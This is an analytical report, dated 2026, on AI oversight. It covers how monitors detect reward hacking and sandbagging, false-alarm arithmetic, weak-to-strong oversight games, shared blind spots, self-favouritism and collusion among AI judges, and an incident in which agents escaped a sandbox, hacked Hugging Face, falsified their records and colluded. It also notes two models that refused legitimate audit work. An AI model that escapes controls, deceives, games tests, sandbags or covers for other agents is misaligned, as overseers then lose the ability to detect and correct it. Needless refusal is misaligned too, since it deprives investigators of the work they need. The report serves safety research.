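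Two more delays became widely known only at the end of November, when the heads of both companies were calling for slower development. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes both delays.

- **OpenAI** paused the training and testing of its most capable model in September, and said that this had a real competitive cost. TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of security incidents. In one, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached public chatbot services, which led to a leak of users' images. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites.
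- **Anthropic** put off the first stage of training for its next generation of models by six weeks, and said that no incident had caused the delay.

OpenAI again seems to have reacted to evidence of danger, whereas Anthropic says it delayed before anything went wrong. Anthropic most likely did so because it believed the next generation would be more dangerous. But politics may have played a part, since each company used its own delay as proof that it took safety seriously while arguing for limits on everyone.

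OpenAI also has an interest in stressing how much its pause set it back. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue that common standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and that argument is stronger if caution puts a company at a disadvantage. But they also write, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power.

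The completed delays of known length lasted two to six weeks. The leading companies have stayed within a few months of one another, so a company could delay that long and remain competitive. Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that competing developers can stop for weeks when they are worried enough. Neither has accepted a delay long enough to risk its place among the leaders, and the promise that Anthropic withdrew in February could have required such a delay.

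### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in autumn 2026. *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported the dismissals on 2 October, and OpenAI publicly defended them a week later. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) presents both sides.

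OpenAI described a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three dismissed employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but did not say what the information was. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers had already given their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from anything he shared. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term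 interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

Public information is not enough to determine who is right. An outside investigation does not entitle staff to share everything, and a company can have honest reasons to enforce its secrecy rules. But OpenAI has given too little detail to rule out the researchers' explanation. Competition could have contributed in either case, because technical secrets are worth more when rivals are close. Safety work with outside examiners or other companies requires staff to share some of what they know, so it becomes riskier for them when their company guards its secrets more strictly.

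The dismissals could weaken oversight even if OpenAI was within its rights. The three researchers feared that the company's messages about their departure had discouraged others from disagreeing openly. They also urged OpenAI to keep the promise Altman had made weeks earlier to admit outside safety monitors. Embedded evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, who may now wonder which conversations could get them fired.

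### The missing figures

By November, OpenAI was saying publicly, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The timing of GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor supports this. To tell whether safety is gaining or losing ground overall, though, outsiders would need several years of figures on each company's safety staff, safety spending and testing time per model, and no reliable public series exists for any of these.

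The best single figure is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. The 20% applies only to monitored work, so it isn't the share of the company's computing power that goes to safety. If the monitored work used a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would add only 2% to the total. The estimate also describes a single moment, so it can't show a trend.

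Staff figures would need just as much care. An engineer who builds a filter against biological weapons might count as safety staff at one company and product staff at another. If a company doubled its safety team while the rest of its workforce tripled, the team's share of the workforce would shrink.

Testing time is the most misleading of the three when reported as a total. If a company halves the time it spends testing each model before release but releases three times as many models a year, its total testing time rises by 50%. It could truthfully report that it had never tested more, even though it tests each model less.

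## How well AI overseers detect misconduct

When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it had far more evidence than its staff could read. OpenAI's agents had produced about 1,300 records of their work, often millions of tokens long, and had left about 1.2 million file fragments on an unauthorised message board. METR handed most of the reading to AI systems, at a cost of roughly $400,000. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), METR warned that its AI analysts were often unreliable, might have made undetected errors, and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were examining.

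An overseer's accuracy depends on its catch rate, the share of misconduct it flags, and on its false-alarm rate. Researchers can measure these rates only on records where they already know whether misconduct occurred, and companies rarely know this about their agents' everyday work.

### Tests on labelled records

METR had been using AI monitors in its own evaluations without a good way to check them, so it built a dataset to test them. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 records of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. Staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 records by hand, confirmed 1,014 as harmless, and labelled the other 1,676 with the behaviour they found. METR presumed the remaining records were harmless but estimated that it was wrong about 6% of them, so it scored the monitors only on the reviewed ones.

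The tests focused on two kinds of misconduct. The first, reward hacking, is cheating on a task. In one record, OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system for solving a programming problem, but it edited the grading function so that every answer would pass. METR found 103 examples of unprompted reward hacking.

The other kind, sandbagging, is deliberately performing below one's real ability, perhaps to hide a dangerous skill. METR found no severe cases in its existing records, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to hold back or sabotage its work. A second model then removed any mention of these instructions from Claude's written reasoning.

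Each monitor gave records a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The best monitors scored a randomly chosen record with misconduct higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 96% of the time for reward hacking and 91% of the time for sandbagging (AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.91). Guessing would do this half the time.

A monitor's users must also decide which score triggers an alert. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation and compared the monitors at that rate. Hall and Thompson repeated the test a year later.

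| Catch rate of the best overseers at 5% false alarms | METR, 2025 | Hall and Thompson, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward hacking** | 87% | Nearly all |
| **Sandbagging** | 78% | About 80% |

Hall and Thompson used two of METR's original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to review the records. A different prompt might have worked, but Hall and Thompson wanted to stay close to METR's wording to keep the results comparable. A company that relied on either model would need to make sure that the model's safeguards did not stop it from reviewing records.

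Newer models may explain little of the improvement in detecting reward hacking. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the results, puts GPT-5's catch rate at 98%, and GPT-5 was already the best monitor in METR's test. METR's measured rate of 87% comes from about a hundred examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. Some of the remaining difference may come from a different selection of records.

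Overseers have made much less progress on detecting sandbagging, which often leaves no trace in the finished work. When METR hid the agents' written reasoning, the monitors caught about as much reward hacking as before but noticeably less sandbagging. Detecting sandbagging therefore depends on reasoning that is increasingly hidden in newer models. Making the reasoning shorter, vaguer or a mixture of languages did not make much difference in METR's tests.

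Even the 80% figure comes from staged cases, and METR warns that many of them are obvious. A model that deliberately hid an ability might look like a slightly weaker model, and a single record might contain no evidence of this, so an overseer may need to compare the model's results across many tasks. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, likewise finds that overseers that read one record at a time miss failures visible only across several.

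Detection was less successful in a more demanding test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) had one team prepare five models, some of which sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) under certain conditions. A second team could question the models, inspect their internal activity and train them further, but it could not reliably tell which ones were sandbagging.

### Why most alerts can be false

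People found some form of labelled misconduct in 62% of the records that METR reviewed. On those records, an overseer that caught 80% of misconduct with a 5% false-alarm rate would be right in about 96% of its alerts. In everyday use, where misconduct is much rarer, most of its alerts would be false.

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs, and 1,000 of them involve misconduct. The overseer flags 800 of these, but it also flags 5% of the 999,000 harmless runs, which is 49,950. Staff receive 50,750 alerts, of which fewer than 2% are real. At half an hour each, checking them would keep more than 12 people busy for a year. For half the alerts to be real, the overseer would have to catch the same 800 runs while flagging no more than about 0.08% of harmless runs, instead of 5%.

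The company could instead add a second overseer or raise the threshold for an alert. Under the table's assumptions, the two overseers are each as accurate as the original and make mistakes independently, and the stricter threshold lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the catch rate to 50%.

| Arrangement | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
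| **One overseer** | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% | 200 |
| **Alert only if both overseers agree** | 640 | 2,498 | 20% | 360 |
| **Alert if either overseer objects** | 960 | 97,403 | 1.0% | 40 |
| **One overseer with a stricter threshold** | 500 | 999 | 33% | 500 |

Requiring both overseers to agree cuts the number of alerts by 94%. It takes little extra computing power, because the second overseer only reads the runs that the first one flags. But it misses another 160 cases of misconduct. Alerting staff when either overseer flags a run catches most of those cases but produces nearly twice as many alerts as a single overseer.

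Real overseers are unlikely to make mistakes independently. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper about using AI for safety research, argues that shared weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training methods may make AI outputs more correlated than those of human researchers. The paper is about research errors, but two overseers built from similar models could repeat each other's mistakes for the same reasons. If the second overseer confirmed 95% of the real alerts but also half of the false ones, staff would still have about 25,700 alerts to check, and only 3% would be real.

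Choosing a stricter threshold may also fail to give a company the false-alarm rate it wants. METR found that its monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10. If nearly every record gets a 0 or a 10, moving the threshold between them changes very little.

OpenAI has reported far fewer alerts than these calculations would suggest. According to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, its internal monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding runs in about five months. It sent people roughly 1,000 conversations with moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff, and none reached the highest level. If the monitor reviewed 20 million runs, it escalated about one in 20,000, so the false-alarm rate at that severity was at most 0.005%, a thousandth of the rate in METR's comparison. A few people could check that many alerts,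 but the figures do not show how much misconduct the monitor missed.

### Counting misconduct instead of catching it

MALT consists of agents taking tests, so Hall and Thompson added a second dataset that covers only risky behaviour by agents working for users "in the wild". They looked especially closely at false alarms, which matter more as agents spread through the economy.

They found that AI auditors can detect several kinds of misconduct fairly well, but trying to catch every case produces more and more false alarms. They do not think the models they tested are feasible where missing even a few cases would be unacceptable, but they consider them extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

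Such an estimate can allow for the overseer's errors without identifying which alerts are wrong. Let *f* be the share of runs that the overseer flags, *c* its catch rate and *a* its false-alarm rate. The share of runs with misconduct, *p*, is then

*p* = (*f* − *a*)/(*c* − *a*).

Suppose the overseer has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and flags 12.5% of all runs. The formula gives 7.5% divided by 75%, so misconduct occurs in 10% of runs. If the company had mistakenly used a false-alarm rate of 4.9%, the estimate would only have risen to 10.1%.

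The method is much less reliable for rare misconduct. In the example with 1,000 bad runs in a million, the overseer flags 5.075% of the runs, and the formula correctly gives 0.1%. With an assumed false-alarm rate of 4.9%, the estimate more than doubles to 0.23%, and with 5.1% it falls below zero. To count rare misconduct, a company needs either an overseer with a very low false-alarm rate or people to check a sample of the alerts.

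*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, used two AI judges to review about 8,600 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents. Some sessions came from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the others from Transluce's own work. One judge looked for "overselling", in which an agent makes misleading or false statements about its success. The other looked for "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission.

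A case counted as severe if the misconduct was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into a working product. Zhang refined the judges' instructions to avoid false alarms in these cases.

| Share of sessions with severe misconduct | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| **Overselling** | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| **Monitor evasion** | 1.9% | 0.0% |

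A false-alarm rate of 5% would have made these estimates useless, because the monitor-evasion judge would have flagged more than 180 of Transluce's 3,671 sessions even if every agent had behaved perfectly. It flagged almost none, so its false-alarm rate for severe cases must have been close to zero in those sessions. The rate could have been higher in SWE-chat, which came from different users doing different work. The judges probably also missed some misconduct, since instructions that prevent false alarms tend to lower the catch rate.

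Severe cases of each kind occurred in about 2% of sessions, so rarely that many users would never notice one. At that rate, a company whose agents handled a million similar sessions a month would have nearly 20,000 of each. Zhang cautions against using the results to compare models because each model worked on a different set of tasks.

### Overseeing a stronger system

In Hall and Thompson's tests, GPT-6 Astra read the work of models at least about a year older than itself. A developer overseeing its newest model may have no stronger model to check it with.

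In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied a weaker system overseeing a stronger one. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" represents the overseer and a "Houdini" tries to defeat it.

The study measures ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Houdini's rating is *d* points higher than the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is

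1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

The Guard's chance of winning is 50% when the two ratings are equal, 24% when the Houdini is 200 points ahead and 9% when it is 400 points ahead. Each model has a general rating, based on people's preferences between different models' answers, and separate ratings for how well it plays the Guard and the Houdini in each game.

Engels and colleagues expected a model to need some minimum general ability to play a game at all. Above that level, they expected its rating in the game to rise steadily with its general ability until it mastered the game. They found this pattern in a simple counting game, then examined four games that resemble oversight more closely.

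| Game | What the Guard must do | Who gains more from general ability? | Estimated success against a Houdini 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mafia** | Find the hidden enemy in a group of six players | Guard | 13.5% |
| **Debate** | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| **Backdoor Code** | Spot a flaw that the Houdini has hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| **Wargames** | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Guard | 9.4% |

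The 400-point gap is in general ability, so the gap within each game can be larger or smaller. The Guard's success rate is highest in Debate, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In all four games, the Guard's chances generally get worse as the gap in general ability grows.

These estimates already assume that a developer splits the gap into the number of steps most likely to succeed. A trusted model can check a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

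Suppose a Guard has a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Against a Houdini 400 points stronger in general ability, the Guard is still 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time. If the developer also has a model halfway between the two, the weaker model can check the middle one, which can check the stronger one. Each Guard is then 400 points ahead of its Houdini and wins 91% of the time, so the chance that both succeed is 83%. More steps would not help, because the added chances of failure would outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps.

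If the Guard starts with no advantage, checking the stronger model in two steps instead of directly lowers the success rate from 9% to 6%.

A race matters here because intermediate models take time to build and check. In the favourable example, a company that skipped the halfway model would raise its risk of failure from 17% to 24%. A company that kept advancing would have to repeat the process, and even with an 83% chance of success each time, it would have a 47% chance of getting through four generations without a failure.

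In three of the games, general ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini, which gives some reason for optimism. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were better at writing hidden flaws that worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to fool the Guard than those of weaker models. Developers may therefore be able to choose forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more as models improve.

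The percentages are less informative about how often real oversight would fail. The models played the Houdini role because a prompt told them to, and a model that can describe an escape in a story may not be able to carry one out. The programs in Backdoor Code were much simpler than real software, and another AI system decided who won the Wargames. Engels and colleagues also tested each step separately, but in a real chain, an early mistake could affect every later step.

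Later work on debate has been less encouraging. *[Research Note] Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debate helps an AI judge recognise sabotaged AI safety research. People perform poorly at this task, so help from AI would be valuable. Debate did little or no better than a single judge. A group of agents that each investigated one possible kind of sabotage raised the AUROC by about 0.09, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

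Specialised training may make up for some of an overseer's disadvantage. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model to investigate other models with planted behaviours. It scored 72.7 on their scale of audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. A small auditor costs less to run, so a company in a race would have less reason to cut back on its use.

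During training, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established under early versions of the reward. Rosu and Wang then changed the reward to compare pairs of investigations. They also had to include models without planted behaviours to keep false alarms rare, and these made up half of the training in the best version.

### Catch rates inside the leading companies

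METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people's knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

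The companies' monitors would have to detect such an attempt. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of METR's findings, puts their catch rate at more than 80%, but in artificial scenarios. The choice of scenarios can make a large difference. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute found that a single monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how researchers generated the test cases.

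The summary also says that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. If an overseer caught 80% of that cheating with a 5% false-alarm rate, about three in four of its alerts would be correct. Staff could reasonably check every alert from such tests, even if the same overseer would raise too many false alarms for them to handle in everyday work.

A rogue deployment might give an overseer several chances to notice it. If it required three suspicious steps and the overseer had an independent 80% chance of catching each one, the overseer would miss all three less than 1% of the time. But an overseer that does not recognise the first step as misconduct may not recognise the others either, so the chance of missing all three could be close to 20%.

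## Whether an AI overseer can be independent of the AI it oversees

An overseer that does well in tests may still misjudge a particular AI system if it shares that system's blind spots or is too lenient towards it. This was a concern in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, because copies of a model that had taken part in the attack read most of the evidence.

About 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack. Most were trying to find out how a program would score their hacking test so they could cheat.

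### Why the investigators relied on AI

Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) estimates that the agents' 1,300 records were as long as 10,000 typical novels. If a novel takes six hours to read, reading all the records would take 60,000 hours, more than 400 times the 144 hours three people would have in six eight-hour days.

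Their AI analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR took no payment for the investigation, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in credits for using Sol. Roughly 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on Sol. Nearly all the others ran on an internal research model that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to Sol. OpenAI had shut that model down, so the investigators couldn't question it.

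Copies of Sol searched every record for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, and rated each finding's importance from 1 to 5. Other copies then read the highest-rated findings and some chosen at random and wrote up their conclusions. The investigators read parts of the records themselves, but an AI analyst had usually chosen the passages.

### What the AI analysts got wrong

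Some of the mistakes were ordinary. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. An early search for deception missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. A narrower search later found 96 records with false entries but missed several others.

Other mistakes favoured the agents under investigation. According to METR, Sol would often "uncritically adopt" their perspective. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a description that made it look harmless, and the first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, which METR had review the behaviour, suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents were organising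 the attack.

METR had no specific evidence that either analyst had deliberately misled it, but it was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. It warned that its method was "not robust to the possibility that these agents were deceptive". Sol had already cooperated with other agents in work it knew to be unwanted, and METR thought that reading about this cooperation might make Sol more likely to side with those agents.

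Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", and Albergotti concludes that the idea of countering AI with AI "came up short" in a real test. That is fair about the analysts' reading of motives, but too harsh on the rest of their work. METR says a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that such an investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in six days without AI. People can check a count of agents or messages against the records, but whether an agent meant to deceive somebody is a matter of interpretation, and there the investigators had to rely more on their analysts. METR suspects that its account may be too charitable about the agents' deceptions and may also overstate how impressive their teamwork was.

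### Shared blind spots

METR's analysts may have been lenient because they shared the agents' blind spots, because they favoured models from their own maker, or because they were deliberately covering for the agents. Reading millions of words of an agent's reasoning might also lead any reader to adopt the agent's point of view. To tell these explanations apart, METR would have needed to give the same records to another developer's model and compare the results. Researchers have studied the first three explanations in separate experiments.

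To measure whether two models share blind spots, one has to allow for the agreement that chance would produce. Suppose two overseers each judge 80% of cases correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so their results match in 68%. If the results actually match in 84% of cases, the overseers have gone half the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement, for a score of

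(0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

Both overseers are then wrong in 12% of cases, three times the 4% expected if their errors were independent. Adding the second overseer still helps.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a refined version of this score that also accounts for each model's confidence and, when a question has several wrong answers, whether both models chose the same one. They compared each of 130 models with models of similar ability from other developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

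They also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). A judge can favor similar models without any loyalty to them, because it will mark a wrong answer correct if it makes the same mistake itself.

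These tests used exam questions and models no newer than early 2025, so they are only indirect evidence of how often two overseers would miss the same misconduct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the general pattern. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the most accurate models made similar errors even when different companies built them.

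*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports what looks like even stronger similarity. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. However, even independent forecasters can have correlated errors, because their forecasts are measured against the same outcomes. If three good forecasters independently give an event a 10% chance and it happens, all three are wrong by 90 percentage points in the same direction. Jo (2026) points out more broadly in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any finding of excessive agreement depends on how much one expects independent models to agree, and on which models and questions one compares. There is good evidence that leading models share blind spots, but no single number measures how many.

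### Favouring its own kind

An AI overseer might recognise a fault in another company's model but excuse the same fault in a model from its own company. To test for this bias, researchers need to keep the work the same and change only which company's model appears to have done it.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, as judges. Each agent received a file with four answers to every question and had to choose the best. A single model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models. A fair judge would therefore choose each label 25% of the time.

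Both agents favoured the labels of more capable models, which could simply be a shortcut to the better answer. They also showed a weaker bias towards the labels of their own companies' models. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. Codex favoured GPT-4o over Claude 3 Opus on general questions but treated them equally on proofs. In the 1,000 runs the researchers checked, neither agent told the user that the labels had affected its choices.

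The bias was easy to remove in this experiment. When the researchers told the agents to load only the questions and answers, both assessed fairly. A vaguer instruction to load only what a fair assessment required worked for Claude Code but not for Codex. Hiding the author of a long record would be harder, because the record may contain the model's name or familiar writing habits.

Other evidence is mixed. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, *Play Favorites*, in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured models from their own families even after expert ratings were used to separate bias from real differences in quality. But *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found no favouritism when Qwen models judged text by a model from their own family. The Qwen models did about as well as a DeepSeek model on some tests and worse on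 others. In other tests by Betley and colleagues, which asked for forecasts and career advice, Claude models favoured Anthropic, OpenAI's models showed no bias, and Google's Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

A model can be most lenient when it reviews work it has just done. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate actions either in a new conversation or in the one where the model had produced them. In a coding test, a model reviewing its own work in a new conversation rated a working solution above a faulty one 99% of the time. That fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in the same response. In another test, models were five times more likely to approve unsafe code when they reviewed it as their own earlier work.

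Telling a model that it had written the code did not produce the bias, and giving it more time to reason did not reliably remove it. The easiest remedy is therefore to start a new conversation for the review. METR's analysts were reading other agents' records rather than their own, so this bias probably doesn't explain their leniency.

Models that report their own misconduct also tend to understate its severity. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the models usually identified the type of misconduct reasonably well, but their severity ratings were almost useless. In one setup, all four models gave a rating of minor to every case of bias they reported, while a separate AI judge rated about half or more of those cases medium or high.

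Nobody has yet established how much these biases affect an AI auditor that investigates serious misconduct by a model from the same company, though Hall and Thompson have begun to study the question. Experiments so far suggest that the bias is real but often small, varies between companies' models, and depends a good deal on how people present the work to the overseer.

### Collusion

An AI overseer can miss misconduct because of a blind spot, excuse it because of bias, or collude by knowingly hiding it. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that all eight leading models they tested, from several developers, sometimes disobeyed their instructions in order to protect another model, although nobody had told them to protect it.

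Two AI overseers with independent weaknesses can correct each other's mistakes, but if they collude, their agreement is not evidence that the work is safe. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* notes that many promising safety methods depend on AI systems not cooperating.

A developer can still use an overseer it doesn't trust. In 2024, Greenblatt and others proposed having one copy of a model check another's work, with precautions to stop the copies from colluding. This is useful to a developer whose newest model is the only one capable enough to understand what its agents are doing. But if the precautions fail, the overseer will keep producing reassuring reports, and the developer may have no other sign that anything is wrong.

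### Whose permission an overseer needs

The company that makes an AI overseer can also limit what it does. METR's analysts at first triggered OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, because the records they had to read were full of hacking. OpenAI then gave METR access to Sol without those safeguards, which METR called "crucial for our work". It also raised METR's speed limit on Sol from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute over the three visits.

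OpenAI was helpful in this case, but as the company under investigation it decided how well the investigators' tools would work, set the period they could examine, supplied the records, and could remove confidential information from the published report. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators also admitted that, while writing and editing the report, they had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. They stood by their findings, but human investigators who hope to be invited back are not completely independent either.

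Hugging Face had less help when safeguards blocked its own inquiry into more than 17,000 recorded events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", because both submit the same dangerous material. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Because it ran the model on its own computers, no outside company could block the work, and the stolen passwords and other sensitive data in the records stayed in-house.

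Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards, and advised other companies to have a suitable model ready before an emergency. But the incident gave American developers a commercial reason to loosen their safeguards. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reported fears that American restrictions on cybersecurity work would drive customers to Chinese rivals. A developer could instead check who its customers are and give trusted investigators wider access, as OpenAI did for METR. That takes more work than loosening safeguards for everyone, and in an emergency it helps only investigators already approved.

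Refusals like those of Anthropic's models in Hall and Thompson's tests also make it harder to find an independent overseer. Only a few companies make models capable of auditing the most advanced agents, so if one company's models refuse and another company is under investigation, few options may remain.

### Ways to make an overseer more independent

An investigator could use a model from a different developer. This removes the most obvious reason for favouritism and probably some of the shared errors, though the most capable models make similar mistakes whoever built them. It may also introduce a new bias. If METR had replaced Sol with a Claude model that favoured Anthropic, the analysts might have been too hard on OpenAI's agents.

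A company in a race would also be reluctant to let a rival's model read its records. To protect its trade secrets, OpenAI let METR publish only thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, so it would hardly have sent all 1,300 records to Anthropic or Google. Investigators could avoid this problem by running an open-weight model on the company's own computers, much as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, but the model would have to be good enough to follow what the agents had done.

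People can check only a small part of an AI analyst's work. If misconduct occurred in 20 of the 1,300 records and the analysts hid all of it, a random sample of 100 records would include at least one of the 20 about four times in five. By Albergotti's estimate, however, those 100 records would be as long as 770 novels and would take one person more than two years to read full-time.

People therefore usually have to check an analyst's claims instead of entire records. METR found even this difficult, because short passages often made little sense without their context. The analysts also wrote well over a thousand pages and often failed to point out the most important findings. Checking is easier when a claim refers to a specific passage. To estimate how complete its records were, METR took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and had an analyst look for the author of each. For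 93 of them, the analyst found the exact action that produced the message, and a person could confirm any of these matches by reading the passage. If an analyst reports finding no misconduct, there is no passage to read, so spot checks are better at catching false accusations than omissions.

Planted test cases can reveal what an overseer omits, because investigators already know what it should find. If investigators mix 50 records of known misconduct in with the real records and the overseer flags all 50, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 6% of such cases. The test also works against collusion if the overseer cannot tell which records are planted, because an overseer that hides real misconduct will then miss some of the planted cases too.

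To check its reconstruction of when the agents acted, METR asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions and found its own estimates accurate to within a few minutes. That was good evidence that the timeline was sound, but it did not test whether Sol could recognise a deceptive agent. To test that, METR would have needed records in which people had already established what the agents did and why.

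Such records can also mislead if they differ from the overseer's real work. Khullar and colleagues found that a model was most lenient towards its own actions when it had just produced them, and often showed little or no leniency when the researchers gave it work by others. A developer that tests an overseer only on a fixed collection of old cases may therefore wrongly conclude that the overseer is fair. The best test cases would come from the same model that the overseer has to judge. METR could not have made new test cases for most of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had shut down the model they ran on.

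## Whether oversight is kept running and keeps up

Even if an AI monitor is accurate, its owner has to run it wherever it matters and update it as models improve. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI later said that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

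### The gap in OpenAI's monitoring

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored many of its largest training runs and most of the work that coding agents did inside the company. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it had concentrated on coding "rather than research workloads", a category that included the July tests.

The tests measured how well the models could hack, so OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. That explains the missing monitors less well, because a monitor that only alerts staff doesn't make a model perform worse. OpenAI had tested the agents' sandbox and probably trusted it to contain them.

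Haste may explain why the monitors were off, but nothing in OpenAI's account shows that anyone left them off to save time or money. An organisation can neglect monitoring until something goes wrong even if it has no competitors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no product to sell, seems to have had a similar gap. In August it reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people outside their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had made several changes, including monitoring tests as they ran.

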